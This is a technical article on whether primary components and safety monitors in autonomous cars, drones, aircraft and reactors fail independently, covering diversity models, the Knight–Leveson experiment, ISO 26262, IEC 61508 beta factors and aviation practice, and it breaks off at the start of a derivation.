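# Failure independence between primary components and safety monitors in the certification of autonomous systems

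## Primary, monitor and what independent failure means

Failure independence means that a failure of one component does not change the chance that another fails on the same occasion. Designers of self-driving cars, drones, surgical robots and other autonomous systems often pair a complex primary component with a separate monitor. The primary does the job, such as perceiving the road or driving the vehicle. The monitor checks the primary and raises an alarm or triggers a safe action when the primary makes a dangerous error. To certify such a system, an assessor or regulator must accept it as safe enough for a stated use, and the case for acceptance often rests on the claim that the primary and monitor will very rarely fail together.

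Monitors have become more attractive with the spread of components that learn their behaviour from data. Engineers have no precise specification against which to verify such a component, and a neural network can be wrong while its output score indicates high confidence (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). A monitor can be much simpler, and so easier to verify. For cars, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, propose a "nominal channel" that drives and a simpler "safety supervisor" that takes over when the nominal channel fails. One of their design principles is to avoid faults that could disable both channels at once, though they add that making the channels different does not by itself guarantee safety.

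### Four outcomes on a demand

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) simulates a car with a simple version of this arrangement. The primary is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, while the primary uses other sensors. If the car comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum safe distance and the primary does not brake, the monitor triggers emergency braking. The monitor has no access to the network's internals, so it can react only to hazardous actions.

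A demand is one occasion on which a component or system must respond correctly, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a demand drawn at random from real operation. For the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, demands are distinct events, perhaps months apart, but driving doesn't divide naturally into demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recommends treating a long period of operation, such as a whole mission, as one demand, because failures on successive sensor readings depend on one another in ways that are very hard to estimate.

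Each demand on the car has one of four outcomes:

| | No alarm, or an alarm too late to help | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Controller is right | Correct and silent: the car drives on | False alarm: the car brakes for nothing |
| Controller fails dangerously | Miss: the car crashes | Caught failure: braking prevents the crash |

A miss is also a joint failure, since the primary has failed dangerously and the monitor has not prevented the consequence. False alarms can cause harm too. For example, if a car brakes hard for no reason, the car behind can run into it.

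Coverage is the share of the primary's dangerous failures that the monitor catches, or caught failures divided by caught failures plus misses. If pA is the controller's pfd, then

P(joint failure) = pA × (1 − coverage).

This equation is true by definition if the coverage figure comes from the same primary under the same conditions of use. A monitor's coverage can change when the primary does. Measuring coverage takes care, because a caught failure is a crash that did not happen. Terrosi and colleagues first ran each simulated trip without the monitor. When a trip ended in a crash, they replayed the recording and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the impact. If they had repeated the trip with the monitor switched on throughout, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

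The monitor needs its own pfd, defined even for demands that the controller handled correctly. A natural definition of this probability, pB, is the chance that the monitor would have raised no effective alarm if the controller had acted dangerously on a given demand. Both components then have a failure probability over the same demands, so it makes sense to ask whether their failures are independent.

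### Separate teams, separate parts, separate failures

Engineers use "independent" to mean several things. Two companies might build the controller and the monitor without talking to each other, using different designs, tools and data, which is called development independence. The car might also run the two on separate computers, with separate sensors and power supplies, so that no single broken part can disable both. This separation removes many common causes, which are single faults, events or mistaken assumptions that can make both components fail.

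Failure independence is a statement about numbers:

P(both fail) = pA × pB.

Littlewood and colleagues remark that only this statistical sense of the word has a formal definition. They describe the informal reasoning behind diverse design, which is that people work differently, so their products differ, and so the products fail on different occasions. Evidence about the people or the products can raise an assessor's confidence, but the safety claim is that the products fail on different occasions.

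The equation is tempting because of what it would save. If the controller and the monitor each have a pfd of 10⁻³ and fail independently, the chance of a joint failure is 10⁻⁶. To show with 99% confidence that a pfd is no worse than 10⁻³, a tester needs about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues, and ten times as many for 10⁻⁴. By the same rule a direct demonstration of 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.6 million. A developer who could assume independence would test each component on a few thousand demands and claim a result that otherwise takes millions. (Some developers argue instead that the monitor is simple enough to contain no faults at all, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.)

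### Demands that are hard for everyone

Two components that share no designer and no part still face the same demands, and some demands are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system acts on the majority's output. They considered the population of all programs that might be written for the task. For each demand x, the difficulty θ(x) is the proportion of that population that fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors; "difficulty" is the later name. In a toy example by Littlewood and colleagues, a team can produce only four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. All but the last fail on a certain demand, so its difficulty is 0.7.

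Now draw two programs from the population, separately and at random. This is a very strong form of development independence, stronger than any real project could achieve. On a given demand x both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so on that one demand their failures really are independent. But operation delivers a varying stream of demands. Averaging over a randomly drawn demand X gives

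P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The squared average is the product of the two pfds, which is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is added to this product and is never negative. It is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently under exactly that condition. If difficulty varies, a demand on which one program fails is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

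Real projects can do more than keep two teams apart. They can impose different methods, languages or sensors on them, so that the two sides find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989, with a separate difficulty function for each method:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)).

The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and zero when the difficulties are uncorrelated. It is negative when the demands that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be if failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify a negative value in a real application at present. The one negative case they cite came from a rather contrived set of programs in an error-seeding experiment, and establishing it took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the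 other.

The lidar monitor is a sensible attempt to make θA and θB differ, because a broken camera does not break the lidar. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different sensors reduces the correlation between physical failures but does not guarantee independence between design faults in the processing of sensor data. Any claim that the correlation between these design faults is low needs positive evidence.

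The same equation holds for one particular pair of components, with no imaginary population behind it. It also holds for classes of demands, if pA and pB vary from class to class. Suppose that 99% of the car's demands come in clear weather and 1% in fog, which blurs camera images and scatters laser light. In clear weather the controller and the monitor each fail with probability 0.001, and in fog each fails with probability 0.1. Suppose too, generously, that within each kind of weather they fail independently. With these invented figures, a million demands would on average bring the following:

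| Weather | Demands | Controller fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 990,000 | 990 | 990 | 1 |
| Fog | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 1,990 | 101 |

Each component has an overall pfd of 0.00199. An assessor who multiplied the two would get a joint failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, but the actual probability is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, some 25 times higher. The difference is the covariance between the weather-dependent failure probabilities. Each component's failure probability is 0.099 higher in fog than in clear weather, so the covariance is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.099², or 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. The monitor therefore catches about 95% of the controller's failures, compared with 99.8% if the two failed independently. Fog is present in only 1% of all demands but in about half of those on which the controller fails, and the monitor is more likely to fail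 in fog.

Fog makes the product of the two failure rates inaccurate only because it affects both components. If the monitor failed at the same rate in all weather, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the rates would give the correct probability of joint failure, however often the controller failed in fog.

A developer who knows about the fog can test separately in each kind of weather and add up the results, as the table does. The sum is still not a safe estimate. Fog varies in thickness, so the two components probably still tend to fail together within the foggy demands. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator treat such a sum as a claim limit, the lowest pfd the developer may claim for the pair. The developer can also split demands only by conditions that somebody has thought of.

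### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Nobody can calculate the difficulty function for a new system, because doing so would require a large number of separately built versions. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson did collect such versions for one small problem, and published the result in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*.

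Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students at the two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The test cases differed between programs so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs, drawn to resemble realistic use, and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong. The versions were good even by this standard, as six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007 and the worst was 0.009.

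The statistical test starts from each version's failure rate. If the versions fail independently, these rates determine the probability that none fails on a given input and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) multiplies this by a million inputs to get 127 expected coincident failures. The experiment produced 1,255, which is about a hundred standard deviations higher. A difference of 2.6 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

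Advocates of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students, objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They held that its student programmers had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that their conclusion covered only one problem, and that results from a later NASA experiment with 20 versions, built by a method close to the critics' own, were also inconsistent with independence. They also disputed the critics' focus on identical faults, of which the critics had found few. In Knight and Leveson's programs, many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code, yet the same inputs triggered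 them. An assessor who compares two designs and finds no common bug has therefore not shown that they will fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, they counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from two of the specification's fifteen geometric conditions. Both require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different vendors made this mistake in all three languages, which illustrates how a demand can be hard for everyone.

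All of these programs did the same job from the same specification. A lidar monitor does a simpler job than the controller and uses different inputs, so the situations in which it fails may overlap less with those in which the controller fails. The roughly tenfold excess of joint failures that Knight and Leveson found therefore can't be used as an estimate for a car, but it does show that developing two components separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

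### Diversity without independence

A second component can still be well worth having. In the fog example, the monitor reduces crashes from 1,990 to 101, a large benefit, though multiplying the failure probabilities would predict far fewer than 101. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that in Knight and Leveson's data the average failure probability was 0.0007 for a single version and 0.000037 for a three-version system with majority voting, a 19-fold improvement. The versions' separate failure rates imply that the system's average would have been about one in a million if the versions had failed independently.

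Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued from such evidence that several diverse channels are a better investment than one excellent program, especially where failure is expensive. The argument depends on the gain from diversity growing as the versions get better. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that diversity helps on average but doubted that the gain is dependable. When they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process, the gain first fell from a factor of 19 to 7 and later climbed as high as 92. In the NASA data, the factor ranged from about 2 to 64 across six operating conditions and tended to be smaller where the single versions were more reliable. The NASA pattern is more worrying because safety-critical components are supposed to be reliable.

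The results for the agent-written programs need similar caution. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all failures among the 48, and voting is very good at suppressing a single bad program. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because enough programs shared the same faults to outvote the rest.

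These figures are also averages over many possible systems, while an assessor has to judge a particular system. Some three-version systems in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that one has to measure how strongly the failures of any given pair of components depend on each other, and cannot infer it from how the two were built.

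## What standards ask for before the system runs

Most safety standards require an applicant to justify independence at design time, before anyone can measure how often the primary and the monitor fail together. The applicant searches the design for causes that could make both components fail, removes or controls each one, and documents the result for an assessor. Car makers call this dependent failure analysis, and aircraft makers do something similar called common mode analysis. IEC 61508, the general standard on which the car industry based its own, adds a formula for the common-cause failures that remain.

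### Splitting a requirement between two components

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles. Engineers give each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily somebody could still avoid the harm. Level D requires the most rigorous and expensive development. QM, for "quality management", is below level A and requires only ordinary quality control.

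ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* contains the rules for ASIL decomposition, which replaces one requirement with two redundant ones and assigns them to two elements of the design. The current edition is the second, ISO (2018), and the comment period on a working draft of the next one closed in March 2026. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), a level D requirement can become two at level B, or one at C and one at A. Any requirement can also become one at the original level and one at QM.

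The QM option is attractive for a car with a learned controller because the developer could build a small monitor to level D and leave the neural network at QM. Decomposition requires that each element be able to satisfy the original requirement without the other, and that the two be "sufficiently independent". If they are not, both requirements keep the original level (Sari and Reuss, 2019, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

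ISO 26262 allows redundant elements to have a lower integrity level only if each one meets the safety requirement alone. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their simplified example of its design, radar, camera and lidar each feed a separate channel, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request one. Every channel sometimes detects an object too late or not at all, so none meets the requirement alone. They conclude that the standard does not let them lower the integrity level of any channel, despite the redundancy, and they regard this as a limitation of the standard.

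The lidar monitor has the same problem, because a monitor that overlooks some obstacles doesn't satisfy a requirement that the car must not hit an obstacle in its lane. The developer could write a narrower requirement, such as braking whenever the lidar reports an object within the safe distance. A monitor might meet this requirement perfectly, but the developer would still have to show that meeting it is enough to prevent collisions.

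The first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, defined independence in nearly the statistical sense. According to the certification company exida, it defined failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. Two elements are independent if no dependent failure leads to the violation of a safety goal. However, the evidence for independence is an analysis of the design, which normally contains no measured probability of joint failure to compare with the product.

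### How a dependent failure analysis proceeds

Besides common causes, the analysis covers cascading failures, in which the failure of one element brings down the other. Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, in *Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs*, describe the procedure for automotive chips, and it works much the same way for a whole car:

1. List the elements that have to be independent and the safety requirement that depends on it.
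2. Look for initiators, the root causes that could make more than one element fail. Analysts work down from a violated safety requirement to the failures that would produce it, and later, when the design is detailed enough, up from each shared part to its possible effects.
3. Identify the coupling factors, such as a shared power network, through which an initiator can reach both elements.
4. Trace the propagation from the root cause to the violated requirement.
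5. Choose countermeasures that prevent the initiator, break the coupling, or detect the failure in time to control it.
6. Verify the countermeasures, for example by simulating the failure, and judge the remaining risk. If it is too high, improve the countermeasures and repeat the evaluation.

Checklists help analysts look for initiators. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a public checklist for car software, includes shared libraries and operating systems, corrupted messages, and one program writing to another's memory or using up its processor time. It also covers development, with entries for the same staff, programming tools, and social and cultural background. Every entry is rated "medium" in importance, so the analyst has to decide which ones matter for a particular design.

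### An analysis of the braking monitor

Suppose that the controller and lidar monitor of the car in the earlier examples run on separate processors in one housing, with a common power supply and clock, and that the camera and the lidar share a bracket on the roof. Both components use a stored map to work out which objects are in the car's path, and one team wrote the requirements for both. An analysis of this invented design might contain the following entries:

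| Initiator | How it reaches both components | Countermeasure | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: the supply voltage drops | Both processors restart while the car is moving | A separate supply for the monitor and its connection to the brakes | Interrupt each supply on a test track |
| Clock: the common clock jumps | Both treat old sensor data as current | A separate clock for the monitor, with a check on the age of its data | Inject timing errors |
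| Sensor mounting: a minor collision bends the bracket | Camera and lidar both point the wrong way | Separate mounting points and a check against the road surface | Tilt the sensors by known angles |
| Calibration: a workshop puts the reference target in the wrong place | Both place obstacles too far to one side | Different targets and procedures for the two sensors | Load wrong calibration values |
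| Map data: the map has the wrong lane layout | Both dismiss an obstacle as outside the car's path | A monitor that works without the map | Drive with deliberately altered maps |
| Requirements: the safe distance assumes a dry road | The controller brakes too late and the monitor triggers too late | A separately derived distance for the monitor, based on the worst permitted road surface | Independent review and braking tests on wet roads |

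The calibration error is hard to detect in operation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that calibration faults shift the measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Comparing the camera with the lidar will not reveal the shift if both sensors have the same error, so the check needs an outside reference.

According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that a vehicle reaches a safe state when a faulty function switches off. A human driver can take over from a failed parking assistant, but a driverless car at motorway speed has to keep steering and braking. It is therefore not enough for the monitor to detect that it has lost power.

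Removing the map from the monitor makes joint failures rarer but false alarms more frequent. Without the map, the monitor may mistake a crash barrier on the outside of a bend for an obstacle straight ahead and brake unnecessarily. The analyst has to weigh these two effects in the safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

Separate hardware does not correct a wrong requirement. Unclear requirements also make it difficult to keep two teams apart. In Boeing's 7J7 project, which led to the flight controls of the 777, the separate software teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*).

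The table contains only common causes. To find cascading failures, the analyst would ask how a malfunctioning controller can affect the monitor. If both send their brake commands over the same network, a controller that floods the network with messages can delay the monitor's command until it is too late. A separate line from the monitor to the brakes prevents this delay.

### Glare and rain

Part 9 excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned. Low sun can blind a camera without causing a malfunction, and so can the fog that hid obstacles from both components in the earlier example. An analyst who looked only for faults in that car could find none shared by the two components and declare them independent, although fog accounted for 100 of the 101 joint failures.

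A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers these limits under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. In this standard, a "triggering condition" is a condition that exposes a weakness in the system, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists methods that ISO 21448 suggests, such as analyzing common triggering conditions and analyzing the system's architecture, including its redundancies. Sari and Reuss proposed in 2019 to extend dependent failure analysis to such technological shortcomings.

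Werling and colleagues offer the most detailed version, which they call dependent performance analysis. Experts first list the conditions that might affect each sensor or the brakes. Engineers then vary these conditions in planned experiments on a test track and keep the influential ones in a probabilistic model. They also keep weak influences that act on several redundant channels, because these can still matter for the system as a whole. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. A model that treats the two as independent can underestimate the risk of a collision.

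The choice of model matters because a conventional fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident, treats its basic events as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) compares such a tree with a causal network for two redundant sensors. Occlusion, when something hides the object, is among the conditions that impair one sensor, and dense traffic is among those that impair the other. An analyst can easily draw these as separate events, even though traffic can hide objects. In a network, the analyst can draw an arrow from traffic to occlusion. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, in the trade publication In Compliance Magazine, cites evidence that analysts come to believe events are independent because the tree shows them separately.

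Another example by Werling and colleagues shows how much can depend on this belief. Three sensors are tested in the same 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. The first misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Assuming independence as a first approximation, Werling and colleagues estimate that the system fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, so the assumption reduces the testing by 99%. But if some condition blinded all three sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that the condition would not occur in the 1,000 encounters.

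### The beta factor in industrial systems

IEC 61508 applies to safety systems in general, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. The current edition is the second, published in 2010. IEC (2026) lists the vote on the third edition of Part 2 as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

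Part 6 of the standard contains a method for putting a number on common-cause failures. It divides a component's failure rate λ into two parts. A fraction β of the failures comes from causes that also disable the redundant partner, and the rest are independent:

common-cause rate = βλ, independent rate = (1 − β)λ.

*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes how an engineer finds β by answering 37 questions about eight kinds of defence and adding up the scores. The questions cover defences such as separate cables, different technologies, staff training and environmental tests. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, β for a pair of redundant units ranges from 0.5% for well-defended electronics to 10% for poorly defended sensors. Failures that automatic self-tests detect have a separate factor.

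Suppose that a plant has two identical shutdown channels, either of which can stop the process. Each fails dangerously and unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, technicians test both once a year (every 8,760 hours), and β is 5%. An undetected failure lasts half a year on average, so one channel alone has an average pfd of λT/2, where T is the time between tests. For the pair, the standard approximation is

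pfd ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

The results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Average pfd |
|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels, assuming independence (β = 0) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two channels, β = 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second channel reduces the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) by a factor of about 18, compared with 171 if the channels failed independently. Common causes account for about 90% of the remaining pfd, although they produce only 5% of each channel's failures. Making each channel more resistant to independent failures would now achieve little, so the engineer should work on reducing β, the share of a channel's failures that come from common causes.

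This correction is useful for ageing valves and overheating circuit boards, but it transfers poorly to design faults. The formula starts from a failure rate that two similar components share, whereas a controller and its monitor do different jobs and have different failure rates. Design faults also have no failure rate that engineers can look up, as they can for a valve. In the draft third edition of Part 2, IEC (2025) states that the probability of systematic failures, which include those from design faults, "cannot in general be quantified". If both channels run the same faulty program on the same inputs, they fail together every time, so β for that fault is 100% however well the cables are separated.

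With two different programs, the shared fraction depends on the demands. In the fog example, the monitor missed 101 of the controller's 1,990 failures, or 5.1%, which looks like an ordinary beta factor. However, the fraction is 0.1% in clear weather and 10% in fog. If the car moved to a region where 10% of demands occurred in fog instead of 1%, the overall figure would rise to 9.2% with no change to the hardware, software or maintenance. An engineer who asked only about the equipment, and not about where the car will operate, would miss this change.

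Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no information on how the standard's writers assigned scores to the answers, so nobody can add new questions consistently. They propose 33 further questions and a different calculation that caps β at 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the company's safety culture. These limits are also based on judgement and experience.

The draft third edition still limits the method to hardware failures, its original field. The title of the relevant annex in the draft of Part 6 (IEC, 2025) refers to "hardware-related common cause failures". The draft of Part 2 adds a mandatory annex on common cause failure analysis, with sections on initiators and propagation, which brings the general standard closer to the car industry's approach.

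### Independence rules for aircraft

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes two recommended practices for civil aircraft systems. ARP4754 covers the development process, and ARP4761 covers the safety assessment. The current editions are ARP4754B and ARP4761A, both from December 2023.

ARP4754 distinguishes functional independence from development independence. Two functions are functionally independent if they rest on different requirements, which makes a common requirement error less likely. For instance, wheel brakes and reverse thrust slow an aircraft on the runway in different ways. The standard applies development independence only to the items that carry out the functions, such as computers and software. Programs that two teams write from one specification can have development independence without functional independence.

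The distinction affects how rigorously the applicant must develop each component. Development assurance levels run from A, the most rigorous, to E. Revision A of ARP4754 (2010) set out these options for two functions that can cause an accident only if both go wrong:

| Worst effect of the combined failure | Without independence | With independence, unequal levels | With independence, equal levels |
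|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Both at A | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
| Hazardous | Both at B | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

The unequal option allows a complex primary at level C if its monitor is at level A. The primary's level must still match the worst effect its errors can have on their own, so level C isn't enough if the primary can do serious harm before the monitor reacts. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) note that monitored architectures are among those recommended for commercial aircraft, and use them as the basis of a probability argument for very simple monitors.

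ARP4761 describes common mode analysis, which checks whether the claimed independence holds in the actual design. A fault tree may show that an accident requires both the primary and the monitor to fail. For each such combination, the analyst goes through a checklist of possible common sources of failure, including specification errors, shared components, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. Related analyses cover equipment installed in the same part of the aircraft and events outside the system. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of a bursting engine, whose debris can disable several components at once.

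Ashmore and colleagues found that the 1996 edition of ARP4761 gives techniques for identifying vulnerable elements but not for protecting against common software failures. The aviation software standard DO-178C discusses dissimilar programs and notes that their degree of dissimilarity usually cannot be measured. Developers therefore use dissimilarity as additional protection rather than as a substitute for careful development.

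The Airbus A320 followed the same principle. Its flight control system has two types of computer with different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, and Airbus wrote different software for each of the four kinds of channel, all to the highest software level of the time. During the aircraft's first 1.5 million flight hours, one flight lost both computers of one type after the air conditioning failed, because both contained parts from a batch that could not tolerate the required temperatures. The computers of the other type took over, so the separate design protected the aircraft from a shared fault that duplicate computers alone would not have survived.

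A system can also have diversity in some parts but lack it in a critical one. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. The algorithm for removing false spikes from the measured angle of the airflow was poor and had no diverse backup, which made sensor processing a single point of failure.

### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 covers components that a developer cannot assure by conventional means. ASTM International first issued the practice for drones in 2017, and the 2021 edition, F3269-21, extends it to aircraft systems generally. The practice describes a run-time assurance architecture, in which simpler, better-assured components keep a complex function within safe limits while the aircraft operates.

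A drone, for example, might have a learned planner that chooses a route inside a permitted area. If a safety monitor predicts that the drone is about to leave the area, a switch disconnects the planner and hands control to a recovery function, which might make the drone turn back or land. An input manager checks the data these protective components depend on. The applicant must show that the monitor triggers early enough for the recovery function to work, even if the planner does the worst thing it can.

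This arrangement requires less knowledge of the planner, because the safety argument need not include its failure rate, but a common cause can still make both the planner and the monitor fail. If both take the drone's position from the same satellite receiver, a position error of 200 metres can send the drone outside the area while the monitor calculates that it is inside. Checking the input data is therefore as important to independence as separating the planner from the monitor. The recovery function needs the same scrutiny, since a correct alarm is useless if the drone needs the faulty position data to turn back.

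### Ariane 5 and other common software failures

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 after both of its inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's motion, shut down. The two units had identical hardware and software. In each, a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off failed when the software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small enough to fit.

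Each step of a dependent failure analysis has a counterpart in this accident. The initiator was an assumption about the flight path that no longer held. Identical software and nearly identical measurements coupled the two units. The failure propagated through a safety measure that made a unit shut itself down when it detected an error, which makes sense if the error comes from a random hardware fault and the backup is healthy. An analyst who asked which input ranges the software assumed, and whether both units shared the assumption, could have found the problem on paper. Possible countermeasures included disabling the calculation at lift-off and testing the units with the new flight path.

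Ashmore and colleagues describe a similar failure at NATS, the British air traffic control company. A software fault shut down both its primary flight data server and the standby server, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights.

In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost together as it landed in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The Taiwan Transportation Safety Board traced the failure of these redundant computers to a common cause in their monitoring. A comparison between the command and monitoring channels in each computer produced a false alarm in all three. An analyst assessing the braking monitor should therefore also look for conditions that could produce false alarms in several protective devices at once.

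### What a completed analysis establishes

A completed analysis shows that competent people looked for common causes, addressed those they found and left a record that others can check. It does not measure how often the components fail together. Even perfectly addressing every entry in the braking monitor's table would not show how often the controller and the monitor are wrong about the same obstacle.

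The case for relying on the analysis anyway is that no feasible test could replace it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that must avoid a vehicle partly blocking its lane. They allow a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in this situation, and demonstrating that would take about two million successful trials. If the situation arises once in 50 hours of driving, as they assume, the trials would require 100 million hours on the road. Staging two million encounters on a test track is also unrealistic. Any change to the system could force the developer to start the trials again.

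The case for analysing the design is stronger when a common cause is rare, because testing is unlikely to reveal it. The software in the A330 had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar event, and no test programme before certification could have come close to that number. But an analyst can see from a design document that three computers use the same comparison.

The analysis does not have the numerical meaning that a test would have, although its defenders are right that testing cannot replace it. The probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, so IEC 61508 adopts a convention that an applicant who meets all of the standard's requirements may claim to have achieved the target failure rate. Nuclear regulators are more open about the basis for such claims. Their common position, quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, describes the current choice of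 methods for making programs fail differently as "founded on engineering judgment" and further scientific support for it as an open research issue.

Testing can also provide evidence against an analysis long before it could confirm that the system meets its target. In the fog example, if failures were independent, the car would have on average 0.4 joint failures in 100,000 demands. It would actually have about ten, which would be ample evidence against independence, provided that someone could recognise them as joint failures.

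## Claiming that a simple monitor has no faults

A dependent failure analysis does not produce a probability of joint failure, but for one kind of system Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the components fail independently. The monitor has to be so simple that it might contain no dangerous faults. The assessor estimates the primary's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability that the monitor contains at least one dangerous fault.

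The idea came from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems can shut down its reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. A regulator might accept that it very probably has no design faults, even without ever being certain. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine the probability that the simple system has no faults with the pfd of the complex one, and then extended the method to monitors.

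### What it means for a monitor to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never fail dangerously, however long it operates. They avoid the word "correct" because a program is correct relative to a detailed specification, which may itself be wrong. A perfect monitor can have harmless bugs. In their equations, pA is still the primary's pfd, but pB is now the probability that the monitor is imperfect, not its pfd.

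An assessor can assign a probability to a fixed fact about a finished program by treating the program as a random draw from those that might have been written. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain a closely related model with two urns. One urn holds every demand the system can encounter, and its black balls are the demands on which the primary fails. The other holds every program that comparable teams might produce for the monitor with the same methods, and its black balls are the imperfect programs. Building the monitor is one draw from the urn of programs, and pB is the chance that the ball is black. Each demand in operation is then a new draw from the urn of demands.

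### Deriving the bound

On a random demand, there are four possible combinations:

| | Monitor is perfect | Monitor is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Primary works | System is safe | System is safe |
| Primary fails | System is safe, because the monitor catches the failure | System may fail |

The derivation takes three steps.

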